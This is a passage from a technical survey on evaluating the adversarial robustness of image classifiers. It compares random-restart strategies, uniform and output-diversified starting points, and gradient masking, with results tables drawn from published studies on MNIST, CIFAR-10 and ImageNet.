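| DENOISE | 46.16% | 44.68% | 32.99% | 7.5% |
| S3TA (16 rounds) | 47.76% | 47.09% | 36.83% | 9.8% |

Replacing the sign update with Adam lowered S3TA's accuracy by about ten points using 250 gradient evaluations per image, while 100 restarts of the original attack used 10,000 and lowered it by less than one point. An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong class, reduced accuracy to 9.8%. Zoran and colleagues preferred the targeted attack because ImageNet has many near-identical classes, such as similar dog breeds, and confusing two of them matters little. That is a sensible reason to choose a different threat model, but the figure of about 47% overestimated robust accuracy in the ordinary sense by roughly 37 points, and the flat restart curve did not reveal this.

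*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) reports a much longer series of restarts against a ResNet-18 trained with OA-AT, a form of adversarial training, and evaluated on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Robust accuracy under 50-step PGD levelled off as restarts increased and was 55.37% after 1,000 restarts. A single 1,000-step run gave 56.15%. One 100-step run of GAMA-PGD, which uses a different surrogate loss, reduced accuracy to 51.40%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 50.88%. The 1,000 restarts used 50,000 gradient evaluations per surviving image but still missed adversarial examples on about 4% of the test set that GAMA-PGD found with 100.

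The third case is SPROUT, a training method that Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Self-Progressing Robust Training*. It adjusts the training labels, adds random noise and blends pairs of images, without generating adversarial examples. Cheng and colleagues attacked three CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 0.03 with 20-step PGD and up to 10 random starts.

| Random starts | Adversarial training | TRADES | SPROUT |
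|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.88% | 57.02% | 64.58% |
| 3 | 45.67% | 56.84% | 62.53% |
| 5 | 45.52% | 56.77% | 61.98% |
| 8 | 45.52% | 56.70% | 61.38% |
| 10 | 45.21% | 56.70% | 61.00% |

The SPROUT paper concluded that restarts reduce every method's accuracy "by a small margin" and leave the ranking unchanged. But SPROUT's accuracy fell by 3.6 points, compared with 0.7 for adversarial training and 0.3 for TRADES. It was still falling at ten starts, losing 0.20 points per start between 5 and 8 starts and 0.19 between 8 and 10. SPROUT belongs to the same broad family as logit squeezing, since both change what the network learns to output without showing it adversarial examples. Mosbach and colleagues' logit squeezing network for MNIST kept 39.0% accuracy after one run of a tuned attack, but only 5.0% after 10,000. SPROUT may not collapse in the same way, but ten starts are too few to rule it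 out.

Other figures for SPROUT disagree with each other. Cheng and colleagues' main results give 66.23% under a single 20-step run, while the restart table gives 64.58%. For 100 steps and 10 restarts, the main results give 64.32% and the appendix gives 61.18%. The main results also show the accuracy of an adversarially trained VGG-16 (an older network design) rising from 36.29% after one 100-step run to 36.8% after ten. Extra runs can almost never raise accuracy if an image counts as broken when any run breaks it, so one likely explanation is that the evaluators averaged the runs or scored them in some other way.

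Cheng and colleagues' TRADES result offers a rough check on their attack. They appear to have attacked the network released by the TRADES developers, which Gowal and colleagues also attacked, at the nearly identical ε of 0.031. Cheng and colleagues' curve was flat at 56.70%, whereas Gowal and colleagues reached 54.05% with a tuned 50×20 attack and 53.05% with all of their attacks combined. Cheng and colleagues' attack therefore seems to overestimate this network's robust accuracy by more than three points, and it probably overestimates SPROUT's too. No stronger attack on SPROUT seems to have been published, so its 61% remains a poorly tested upper bound.

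### Comparison with exact answers

A restart curve shows how far measured accuracy has fallen, but finding how much further it could fall requires knowing the true robust accuracy. For the small MNIST networks that Tjeng and colleagues searched exhaustively, about one in 350 of the images that survived the gradient attack was vulnerable at ε = 0.1, and about one in six at ε = 0.4. An attack that measures robust accuracy almost exactly at one ε can therefore overestimate it badly at a larger one, even for the same network design.

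For larger networks, researchers can sometimes prove a lower bound on robust accuracy instead of computing it exactly. If the bound is close to the accuracy measured under attack, the true value is close to both. Mosbach and colleagues note that such bounds are usually too low to be useful unless developers train the network specifically to raise them, and that this training may interfere with the defence being evaluated.

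The gap between the robust accuracy measured with restarts and the lowest figure from any attack shows how much, at least, the restarts overestimate true robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues pooled the results of plain PGD, MultiTargeted and a mixture of the two, counting an image as broken if any of them broke it.

| Model | Plain PGD with the most restarts | All attacks pooled | Images that PGD missed, out of 10,000 |
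|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST challenge model | 88.21% (1000×1800) | 88.18% | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 challenge model | 44.51% (1000×180) | 44.03% | 48 |
| TRADES model, CIFAR-10 | 53.70% (1000×180) | 53.05% | 65 |

The difference of three images on MNIST does not rule out other adversarial examples, because the attacks in the pool all follow gradients from random starts and could miss one with a tiny basin of attraction. The pool is better at revealing a poor choice of loss, as it does for the two CIFAR-10 models, than at finding isolated maxima.

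### What makes a curve steep or flat

Gradient masking can produce either shape of curve. One form makes the loss surface rugged, with many local maxima. Mosbach and colleagues found this for the MNIST network with clean logit pairing when they plotted the loss around test images along two random directions. Most runs stop at a poor local maximum, but a few starts lead to a misclassified point, so p is small but not zero and the curve keeps falling over many restarts. Restarts work against this kind of masking, but they take a lot of computation.

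In the other form, the gradient gives the attack no useful direction from almost any start. This happened with the CIFAR-10 model whose logits were so large that the cross-entropy gradient rounded to zero. Here p is close to zero on many vulnerable images, so the curve is flat from the beginning. More restarts only add computation, whereas changing the loss or rescaling the logits can expose the errors immediately.

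Plots of the loss surface do not reliably distinguish gradient masking from real robustness. For an MNIST network trained with adversarial logit pairing on clean images, Mosbach and colleagues found a local maximum at the unaltered image, which would normally suggest masking, yet the network kept 88.9% accuracy after 10,000 restarts. They could not determine whether its small advantage over adversarial training was real robustness or came only from the distorted surface. Zoran and colleagues found that the loss surfaces of S3TA looked smooth and took this as evidence against masking, but Adam still found errors on about a fifth of the images that the sign update had missed.

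Another common test for masking is to compare PGD with an attack that doesn't use exact gradients, such as SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs at many randomly perturbed points. If SPSA beats PGD, the gradients may be misleading. On the clean logit pairing network for MNIST, SPSA left 44.8% accuracy, against 62.4% for default PGD, which suggested masking. But SPSA also beat default PGD on the adversarially trained network, 92.9% against 95.2%, although that network's robustness was largely real. Tuned PGD beat SPSA on both networks. A better result from SPSA therefore shows that the PGD settings were weak, but not whether the model caused the weakness. It is also weak evidence against masking when SPSA does worse than PGD. On S3TA, SPSA left 59.60% accuracy, far above the gradient attacks, and so did not reveal that using Adam would lower accuracy by ten points.

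When there is no obvious gradient masking, local nonlinearity explains much of the difference between MNIST and CIFAR-10. A linear model has at most one peak per wrong class, so p, the chance that one restart succeeds, is seldom tiny. With a strongly curved model, the ball can contain any number of peaks that an attack reaches only from a small region of starting points. Gowal and colleagues measured local nonlinearity by computing the gradients of all the logits at 100 random points around each of ten test images and collecting them in a matrix. A linear model has the same gradients everywhere, so a few directions account for nearly all of the matrix. Their CIFAR-10 models came close to this pattern, but Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model did not.

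Gowal and colleagues trained two MNIST networks, a large one and a much smaller one that behaved more linearly. With the same compute, plain PGD was the stronger attack on the large network, where it lowered robust accuracy to 91.98%, compared with 92.96% for MultiTargeted. On the small network, MultiTargeted was stronger, with 73.56% compared with 74.13% for PGD. They concluded that a less linear model needs more restarts with a single loss, because splitting the restarts among nine targets leaves too few for each.

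Even if a model is nearly linear, its measured robust accuracy can level off well above the true value as restarts increase if only one or two wrong classes are within reach, as in the V-shaped example. Gowal and colleagues suggest this is why plain PGD stagnated on their CIFAR-10 models. They saw a related effect on ImageNet at ε = 16/255. Under plain PGD, DENOISE had higher measured robust accuracy than the standard ResNet-152 that its developers had trained the same way, but the two models were level under MultiTargeted. DENOISE had shown an advantage against attacks with random targets, and Gowal and colleagues infer that it leaves fewer wrong classes within reach, which makes plain PGD miss more often. More restarts of plain PGD would have lowered neither model's figure much, so the misleading ranking would have remained.

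## Starting from a uniformly random point in the perturbation ball

Most restart experiments so far have started each run at a uniformly random point in the perturbation ball, and this is still common practice. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), for example, runs 20-step PGD from random points in the ℓ∞ ball with three restarts. Three restarts give at least a 95% chance of success only on images where p, the chance that one run succeeds, is at least 0.63. More restarts help only if the new starts lead the attack somewhere new, which uniform starts often fail to do.

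### Drawing the point

The procedure depends on the norm. For image x with d values and a pixel range of 0 to 255:

```
ℓ∞:    draw each δᵢ separately and uniformly from [−ε, ε]

ℓ2:    draw d independent Gaussian values, giving a vector g
       draw u uniformly from [0, 1]
       δ = ε · u^(1/d) · g / ‖g‖₂

both:  x₀ = x + δ, with every value clipped to [0, 255]
```

The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, so its ball is round. Dividing g by its length gives a direction that is not biased toward any axis. The exponent 1/d is needed because the volume of a ball of radius r grows as r^d, so almost all of the volume lies just beneath the surface. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so 99% of uniformly random points lie beyond 99.8% of the radius.

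Clipping never moves a point out of the ball, because the original image is valid and clipping can only bring values closer to it. But it makes the distribution of starting points slightly non-uniform. For a colour value of 3 and ε = 8, about 31% of draws fall below zero and end up at exactly 0. An evaluator can avoid this by drawing from the allowed interval, here 0 to 11.

| Mistake | Consequence |
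|---|---|
| Restarting a deterministic attack from the clean image, or resetting the random seed before each run | Ten runs use ten times the compute and break exactly the images that one run breaks. Ten independent random starts would break an image with p = 0.1 about 65% of the time. |
| ℓ∞: drawing from [0, ε] instead of [−ε, ε] | Every start is a brighter copy of the image, and all starts come from one of the ball's 2^3072 equal corner regions. |
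| ℓ2: using the radius ε·u instead of ε·u^(1/d) | Half of the starts fall in the inner half of the radius, which holds about one part in 10^925 of the volume. |
| ℓ2: drawing from the ℓ∞ cube and not projecting | The start is about 32 times too far from the image. |
| Not clipping to the pixel range, at the start or later | The attack can count an error on an image that could not exist, so measured robust accuracy is no longer an upper bound. |

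The first mistake is the most serious because the evaluation appears to include restarts but has none. The ℓ2 radius mistake probably matters much less, since one strong attack, described below, deliberately starts halfway to the boundary.

### Random starts compared with clean starts

The simplest alternative is to start at the unaltered image. PGD can use this start only once, but for a single run it is often as good as a random start or better.

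Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, trained several CIFAR-10 networks on adversarial examples from one-step attacks, then attacked each network at ε = 8/255 from both kinds of start. They used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient, and PGD with seven steps of size 2. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

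| Attack used in training | FGSM, clean start | FGSM, random start | 7-step PGD, clean start | 7-step PGD, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from random starts | 55.8 | 63.6 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| One step towards the most confusable class, from random starts | 62.6 | 70.2 | 46.8 | 48.4 |
| One step towards the least likely class, from random starts | 46.6 | 56.6 | 34.1 | 36.0 |
| FGSM from the clean image | 99.1 | 68.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

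On the first three networks, the random start weakened FGSM by about 8 to 10 points and seven-step PGD by less than two. At least part of this happens because the steps are too short to reach the best change from some starting points. Suppose the best change to a colour value is +8. One step of 8 from the clean image gets there, while a random start at −5 reaches only +3. If the loss were linear, FGSM from a random start would achieve on average 75% of the largest possible increase. Seven steps of 2 cover 14, but the ball is 16 wide, so one value in eight would still fall short of its best position. Wang and Zhang report that the effect becomes very small as the number of steps grows.

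Larger steps can also remove the disadvantage. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tuned the step size of seven-step PGD over values from 0.2ε to 2ε. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, robust accuracy was 43.2% from a random start and 43.27% from the clean image, a difference of about seven images in 10,000.

The last network in the table had 99.1% accuracy under FGSM from the clean image, far above its 55.2% on unaltered images, because it had learned to infer the correct label from the perturbation itself. A random start lowered its accuracy under FGSM to 68.6%, partly exposing the gradient masking. Seven steps of PGD exposed the masking completely from either start.

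Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found a similar effect on ImageNet. They attacked an Inception v3 classifier trained on one-step adversarial examples. A single step of size ε = 16/256 towards the least likely class gave an error rate of 26.6%. Taking a random step of ε/2 and then a gradient step of ε/2 raised it to 64.8%. Two gradient steps reached only 58.3%, so on this network a random direction was a better first step than the gradient. Starting with a random step also raised the error rate on an undefended Inception v3, from 69.6% to 80.0%. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the loss is generally less smooth near the original images, and that a small random step moves the attack out of the most sharply curved region.

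These results suggest starting the first run at the clean image and the other R − 1 runs at random points. This uses no extra compute and includes whichever start is stronger on a given network. The restart formula then applies to the R − 1 random runs.

### Corners, Gaussian noise and the FAB rule

Tramèr and colleagues drew a Gaussian value for each pixel value, kept only its sign and multiplied it by ε/2. Their random step therefore lands on a random corner of a cube half as wide as the perturbation ball, rather than at a uniformly random point. *Torchattacks* (2020), a library of attacks for PyTorch, includes the same start. Its published formula clips only to the ball, so anyone implementing the attack from it must add the clip to the pixel range.

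A full-size random corner sets every value to +ε or −ε. On average, half of the values then start at the edge opposite their best position and must cross the whole ball, which takes eight steps when ε = 8 and the step size is 2.

Gaussian noise clipped to the ball falls between uniform noise and random corners. If its standard deviation is ε, about 32% of values land outside the ball and are clipped to its edge. With a much larger standard deviation, nearly all of them are, which is almost the same as starting from a random corner. None of these studies compared uniform, corner and Gaussian starts under the same multi-step attack, so there is little evidence for preferring one over another.

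FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, uses a more deliberate rule. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, designed it to find the smallest perturbation that changes the label, whereas PGD accepts any perturbation inside the ball. Each FAB step approximates the decision boundary by a flat surface and moves towards it while staying close to the original image. The first run starts at the clean image. Every later run starts at a random point whose distance from the image is

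min(u, ε) / 2

where u is the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far, or infinity if there is none. With ε = 8, later runs start at distance 4 until FAB finds a perturbation smaller than 8. If it finds one of size 6, the next run starts at distance 3. Later runs therefore concentrate on the region where a smaller perturbation might lie. For an input that survives at ε, min(u, ε) never falls below ε, so every restart begins exactly halfway out.

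Croce and Hein compared 10 and 100 restarts of FAB on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with five values of ε for each norm. With 100 restarts instead of 10, average robust accuracy fell from 46.18% to 45.47% for ℓ∞, from 36.41% to 35.57% for ℓ2, and from 33.26% to 29.46% for ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes. With 100 restarts of PGD, it was 46.07%, 44.94% and 49.51%, respectively. Comparing FAB with PGD does not isolate the effect of the starting rule, because the two attacks also differ in how they move.

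### Why uniform starts resemble one another

Uniform starts are far apart in pixel space, but the model's scores hardly differ between them. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, a typical start in the ℓ∞ ball lies about 32ε from the clean image in Euclidean distance, and two starts are about 45ε apart.

Suppose a score is linear, so that a change δ moves it by w₁δ₁ + … + w_dδ_d. If each δᵢ is uniform on [−ε, ε], it has mean 0 and variance ε²/3. The variances add, so the score moves by a typical amount (one standard deviation) of

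ε‖w‖₂ / √3

where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. An attacker who knows the weights sets each δᵢ to ε times the sign of wᵢ and moves the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. If all the weights have the same absolute size c, the two movements are εc√d/√3 and εcd. Their ratio is

1/√(3d) = 1/√9,216 = 1/96

A typical uniform start therefore moves the score about 1% as far as the worst-case perturbation does. The best of 1,000 starts would usually move it only about 3% as far. The other simple starts give similar results.

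| Start, for 3,072 equal weights | Typical distance from the clean image | Typical movement of the score, relative to the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Half-size ℓ∞ start, as in FAB (if drawn uniformly) | 16ε | 1/192 |
| Uniform in the ball | 32ε | 1/96 |
| Gaussian with standard deviation ε, clipped | 40ε | 1/77 |
| Random corner | 55ε | 1/55 |
| Worst-case corner | 55ε | 1 |

The ratio for a uniform start is smallest when all the weights are equal. It is about 1/77 when the weights are drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and 1/√3, or about 0.58, when only one pixel value matters.

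*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives an early proof of such a gap for linear classifiers under the ℓ2 norm. To change the label, random noise must be about √d times as large as the worst-case perturbation, where d is the number of input values. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the result to an attacker who picks the worst perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace, which lowers the factor to about √(d/m). With 3,072 input values and a 100-dimensional subspace, the factor is 5.5 instead of 55, so even this limited search needs a perturbation only about a tenth as large as random noise does.

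Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, proved the corresponding result for every ℓp norm. For ℓ∞, the factor is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, up to constants. They also extended the result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary is approximately flat near the image, replacing w with the gradient at the nearest boundary point.

Measurements on a real network agree with this. The logits of uniform starts were only 0.38 apart, compared with 6.41 for the output-diversified starts described in the next section.

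The narrow spread of scores affects which wrong class a run climbs towards. In the V-shaped example, which has a single input number, half of all starts led to the right peak, but the start has much less influence when there are thousands of input numbers. Suppose wrong class A leads wrong class B by 0.5 at the clean image, and a worst-case change could move that gap by 9.6. A uniform start typically moves it by 0.1, so B leads at only about one start in 3.5 million. Under the margin loss, nearly every run would begin by climbing towards A, even if only B can be reached. This helps explain why hundreds of restarts of plain PGD missed images that Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack broke.

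PGD also removes much of the difference between starts. In Yang and colleagues' seven-step attack, 86.9% of the pixel values finished at the edge of their allowed range, regardless of the start. On four CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, the standard deviation of PGD's robust accuracy over five random seeds was between 0.02 and 0.05 points. Variants of the attack that started at the clean image varied by up to 0.07 points, so the random start added little to the ordinary variation between runs. Different starts may have broken different images, but any such differences nearly cancelled out in the totals.

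### Where the linear argument stops

The argument assumes that the gradient is nearly the same throughout the ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this with a measure called gradient alignment, which is the average of

cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + η) )

over images x and uniform random noise η in the ball. It equals 1 if the loss is linear there and is close to 0 if the two gradients point in unrelated directions. *SORA* (2026), a more recent study of adversarial training, describes the same measure.

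Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked the alignment while training a ResNet-18 on FGSM examples at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single epoch. At the same time, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. The linear argument held fairly well until this drop, but not afterward.

They then reproduced the failure in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise, so a small uniform change switched on many of the network's units. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. On such a network, different uniform starts produce different first steps. The Inception v3 network that Tramèr and colleagues attacked also had a highly curved loss near the images, which is where their random step helped most.

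Alignment can therefore help an evaluator decide whether to run more uniform restarts. Measuring it takes one gradient at the clean image and one at each random point. If alignment is close to 1, changing the target class or the loss is usually a better use of compute. If it is low, uniform starts vary more, but low alignment can also be a sign of gradient masking. Averaging over images can hide a few with low alignment, and those may be the ones on which p is small, so the average should not be the only check.

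## Output-diversified initialization

Uniform starts differ in their pixels but hardly at all in the model's scores, so nearly every run climbs towards the same wrong class. Output-diversified initialization (ODI) instead chooses starts at which the scores differ. *Diversity Can Be Transferred* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020) introduced ODI and also uses the idea, through substitute models, to attack networks whose gradients the attacker cannot see. This section covers only the case where the attacker has the gradients.

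### The procedure

At each restart, the attack draws a random point in the perturbation ball, as ordinary PGD does. It also draws a vector w with one number for each of the C classes, each uniform between −1 and 1. It then takes a few gradient steps that raise the weighted sum of the logits

w·f(x) = w₁z₁ + … + w_C z_C

where f(x) is the vector of logits at x. A positive weight favours raising that class's logit and a negative weight favours lowering it. The update uses the normalized gradient

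v(x, w) = ∇ₓ(w·f(x)) / ‖∇ₓ(w·f(x))‖₂

xₖ₊₁ = Proj( xₖ + η · sign(v(xₖ, w)) )

where η is the step size. For ℓ∞ attacks the division has no effect, because it doesn't change any signs. For ℓ2 attacks, Tashiro and colleagues leave out the sign function, and the division then gives every step the length η.

```
repeat R times:
    draw x uniformly from the perturbation ball
    draw w uniformly from [−1, 1]^C
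    repeat 2 times:
        g = gradient of w·f(x) with respect to x
        x = Proj( x + ε · sign(g) )
    run the attack from x with its usual loss
```

By default, Tashiro and colleagues take two steps of size ε. The allowed range for each pixel value is 2ε wide, so two steps are just enough to move a value from one edge to the other. They also tried 2 to 16 steps with sizes from ε/8 to ε, keeping the total distance at 2ε or more. Mean robust accuracy on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network stayed between 44.42% and 44.47%.

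Two ODI steps add 2R gradient evaluations for each surviving input, which is 10% more for 20-step runs and 2% more for 100-step runs. To keep comparisons fair, Tashiro and colleagues count these steps as part of the attack, comparing 20-step PGD with two ODI steps followed by 18 PGD steps. The attack can check the label after each ODI step, as it does after each PGD step.

Very large logits make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. The weighted sum also avoids this problem, but the attack that follows still needs a loss with a usable gradient.

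### A three-class example

Suppose an input has two adjustable quantities, a and b, which the attacker can set anywhere between −1 and 1, so ε = 1. The true class is 0 and the logits are

z₀ = 2 + 0.4a − 0.2b

z₁ = 1 + 0.9a + 0.1b

z₂ = 0.5 − 0.8a + 0.4b

At the clean input, where a and b are zero, the logits are 2, 1 and 0.5, so the model correctly predicts class 0, and class 1 has the second-highest logit. But the model never predicts class 1, because z₁ − z₀ is at most −0.2, at a = b = 1. The model errs only near a = −1, b = 1, where it predicts class 2.

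When PGD with the margin loss starts at the clean input, it moves towards class 1 and stops at a = b = 1, where the label is still correct. The table shows the point reached after two ODI steps for each of three choices of w.

| w for classes 0, 1, 2 | Gradient of w·f in a and b | Start (a, b) | Logits at the start | Outcome of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.7, 0.2, 0.9) | −0.82, 0.52 | (−1, 1) | 1.4, 0.2, 1.7 | Already misclassified |
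| (0.8, −0.3, −0.6) | 0.53, −0.43 | (1, −1) | 2.6, 1.8, −0.7 | Climbs to (1, 1) and fails |
| (−0.7, 0.9, 0.1) | 0.45, 0.27 | (1, 1) | 2.2, 2.0, 0.1 | Starts at the dead end and fails |

The first direction pushes away from the true class and towards class 2, and the start is itself an adversarial example. The second pushes towards the true class, raising its logit from 2 to 2.6, and the run that follows only reverses this rise before getting stuck at the same point as before. The third pushes away from the true class but towards a wrong class that the attacker cannot reach. Both failures use up a whole restart, and such failures are common. A vector w and its opposite −w are equally likely, and on a linear model they lead to opposite corners of the ball. In this example, a run succeeds exactly when its start has a = −1, so half of all directions fail.

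ODI succeeds in about half of its runs, which is still far better than uniform starts achieve on images. Let a be the average of 1,536 pixel values and b the average of another 1,536. ODI works as before, because its steps move all the values in a group together. With uniform starts, the random values nearly cancel out, so a has a standard deviation of about 0.015. Class 2 overtakes class 1 only when a falls below about −0.29, which is about 20 standard deviations from its mean of zero. Practically every uniform run therefore fails, while five ODI runs have a 97% chance of at least one success.

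Real networks are not linear and usually have more than three classes, so the share of useful directions will differ from one half. With more wrong classes, a random w is also less likely to favour the class the attacker can reach.

### How far apart the starts are

Tashiro and colleagues generated ten starts for each of 100 images on their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and averaged the distances between the logits of every pair of starts. The average was 0.38 for uniform starts and 6.41 for ODI, about 17 times as much. Two steps of ordinary PGD from uniform starts gave 0.43, so the spread comes from following a different random w for each start, not from gradient steps alone.

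They also ran each method 100 times on a single image and plotted histograms of the margin loss. The losses of uniform starts and two-step PGD clustered around −1.0, while those of ODI starts were much more spread out. The final losses after a full 20-step attack also varied more with ODI.

An initialization method is better judged by how many more inputs the attack breaks with the same amount of compute than by how widely it spreads the starts. In the three-class example, the starts at (−1, 1) and (1, −1) are as far apart as any two points in the ball, but only one of them leads to an error.

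### Results at equal compute

Tashiro and colleagues ran PGD with 20 restarts and the margin loss against three adversarially trained networks: Mądry and colleagues' MNIST and CIFAR-10 challenge models, and DENOISE on ImageNet. They used the full test sets for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 10,000 images each, and 1,000 images for ImageNet. The table's step totals include the ODI steps, and every figure is the average of three trials.

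| Network | ε | K×R | Robust accuracy, uniform starts | Robust accuracy, ODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 40×20 | 90.31% | 90.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 20×20 | 46.06% | 44.45% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 50×20 | 43.5% | 42.3% |

ODI broke about 160 more images on CIFAR-10, 12 more on the ImageNet sample and 10 more on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 gain is much larger than the variation between trials, which was 0.02 points. On MNIST the trials varied by up to 0.05 points, so the gain is only about twice that variation.

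They also tested ODI with the Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack, which looks for the smallest ℓ2 change that causes an error. They measured the average size of the smallest change found in ten restarts, so a smaller value means a stronger attack. The ordinary starts were random points at a fixed distance from the image.

| Network | Smallest ℓ2 change, ordinary starts | Smallest ℓ2 change, ODI | Reduction |
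|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.27 | 2.25 | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 6% |
| ImageNet | 1.58 | 1.32 | 16% |

The ranking of the networks changes, since ImageNet benefits most under C&W and CIFAR-10 under PGD, but MNIST benefits least under both.

Tashiro and colleagues plot the results against the number of restarts in their appendix. With enough restarts, ODI beats the ordinary starts in every setting, but its first restart is sometimes worse. They explain that a random direction is not always useful, but at least one is likely to help over many restarts. An evaluator who can run the attack only once therefore has little reason to choose ODI over the clean image or a uniform start.

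Tashiro and colleagues also tried replacing ODI's random directions with those from Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack. These set w to 1 for one target class, −1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, so they never push towards the true class. When used to choose the starts for PGD, they gave slightly lower robust accuracy than ODI's random directions on all three networks: 89.95% on MNIST, 44.33% on CIFAR-10 and 42.2% on ImageNet. With C&W on ImageNet, however, the smallest change was 2.30, much worse than ODI's 1.32 and worse even than with random starts. Avoiding directions that push towards the true class therefore helps PGD, though only by 0.1 to 0.3 points, and can hurt a different attack.

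### More defences and a tuned attack

The same 20×20 attack on six other CIFAR-10 defences gave gains ranging from less than one point to 17 points. The table lists robust accuracy for four of them. The first two train on additional unlabelled images. Feature scattering creates its training examples by moving groups of images apart in the network's internal features.

| Defence | PGD, 1 uniform start | PGD, 20 uniform starts | PGD, 20 ODI starts |
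|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled data (Uesato and colleagues) | 62.63% | 61.93% | 57.43% |
| Unlabelled data (Carmon and colleagues) | 61.17% | 60.77% | 59.93% |
| Feature scattering | 59.69% | 56.49% | 39.52% |
| YOPO, a faster form of adversarial training | 47.70% | 47.07% | 45.09% |

Nineteen additional uniform restarts lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 3.2 points on these four defences. Switching to ODI starts lowered it further on each and reversed the order of the first two. Feature scattering was about 5 points weaker than the best defence under uniform restarts but 20 points weaker under ODI.

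Tashiro and colleagues then tuned their attack to compete with the strongest published results. On the CIFAR-10 challenge model, they used ten ODI steps of size 8/255 followed by 140 PGD steps, whose size fell from 8/255 to 0.8/255 and then to 0.08/255. With 20 restarts of these 150 steps, the attack lowered accuracy to 44.00%, compared with 44.03% for MultiTargeted with 1,000 steps and 180 restarts. They say their attack needs 50 times less computation, but multiplying steps by restarts gives 3,000 and 180,000, a factor of 60.

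The two accuracies differ by only three images in 10,000, so the claim is about compute rather than attack strength. Gowal and colleagues reached 44.03% with all their attacks pooled, so that figure may have taken more than 180,000 gradient evaluations. A more serious weakness of the comparison is that the tuned attack changed the step sizes along with the starts, and Tashiro and colleagues did not report the same step sizes with uniform starts. The factor of 60 therefore reflects the whole attack rather than ODI alone.

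Their untuned attack gave similar results without the special schedule. At 20×20, ODI reached 44.45%, slightly below the 44.51% that Gowal and colleagues' tuned PGD reached at 1000×180, which used 450 times as many gradient evaluations.

On the MNIST challenge model, the tuned attack lowered accuracy to 88.13% at 1000×1000, compared with 88.21% for Gowal and colleagues' PGD at 1000×1800. It succeeded on eight more images with a little over half the compute. To test how stable these results are, Tashiro and colleagues ran the tuned attack 3,000 times on MNIST and 100 times on CIFAR-10, then repeatedly drew subsets of the runs. The attack needed about 1,000 restarts to consistently beat the earlier attacks on MNIST, compared with 20 on CIFAR-10.

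### Why the gain on MNIST is small

Tashiro and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how nonlinear the networks are. They suggest that more nonlinear transformations leave a larger gap between diversity in pixels and diversity in logits, which gives ODI more to correct. This explanation fits if nonlinearity refers to network size, since the MNIST model is the smallest. But it fits poorly with behaviour inside the perturbation ball, where Gowal and colleagues found that the MNIST model was less linear than their CIFAR-10 models.

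By contrast, the argument about linear scores in the previous section implies that ODI should help most when a model is nearly linear and has many inputs. MNIST images have only 784 pixels, and a typical uniform start moves a linear score about 1/48 as far as the worst-case change does, compared with 1/96 on CIFAR-10. Uniform starts therefore differ more on MNIST, and the model's curvature separates them further.

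How much ODI helps may also depend on which adversarial examples PGD misses. On the CIFAR-10 challenge model, PGD missed many because it moved toward the wrong target class, which ODI can correct. On MNIST, where plain PGD beat MultiTargeted, more of the missed examples probably have small basins of attraction, and random directions in the logits are not an obvious way to find those.

The default settings also suit MNIST badly. Tashiro and colleagues say that a step of 0.3 is too coarse for exploring such a large ball, and in the tuned attack they replaced two steps of 0.3 with 50 steps of 0.05. Their untuned ODI attack left accuracy 2.08 points higher than the tuned one, while ODI gained only 0.10 points over uniform starts. Nobody seems to have tested the explanations separately, but the length and settings of the attack mattered far more on this network than the starting points.

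### Tests by other groups

Several groups have since run ODI as a baseline for attacks meant to beat it, so they had no reason to overstate its performance. They mostly confirm a gain of around one point on ordinary adversarially trained networks.

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack*, attacked 12 CIFAR-10 defences with 100 steps and 20 restarts. ODI gave lower robust accuracy than PGD with the margin loss on all 12, by 0.40 to 2.38 points and by 1.3 on average. It also beat MultiTargeted on all 12, but by at most 0.16 points. The table shows four of the defences, including those with the smallest gain over PGD (AWP, which also perturbs the network's weights during training) and the largest (fast adversarial training).

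| Defence | PGD, uniform starts (100×20) | MultiTargeted (100×18) | ODI (100×20) | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 60.50% | 60.17% | 60.10% | 60.04% |
| Pre-training | 56.36% | 55.00% | 54.96% | 54.94% |
| TRADES | 53.95% | 53.25% | 53.09% | 53.09% |
| Fast adversarial training | 45.88% | 43.53% | 43.50% | 43.41% |

ODI used about 2,000 forward passes per image, while AutoAttack used about 7,400. ODI came within 0.12 points of AutoAttack on every defence, tied with it on two and beat it on two others.

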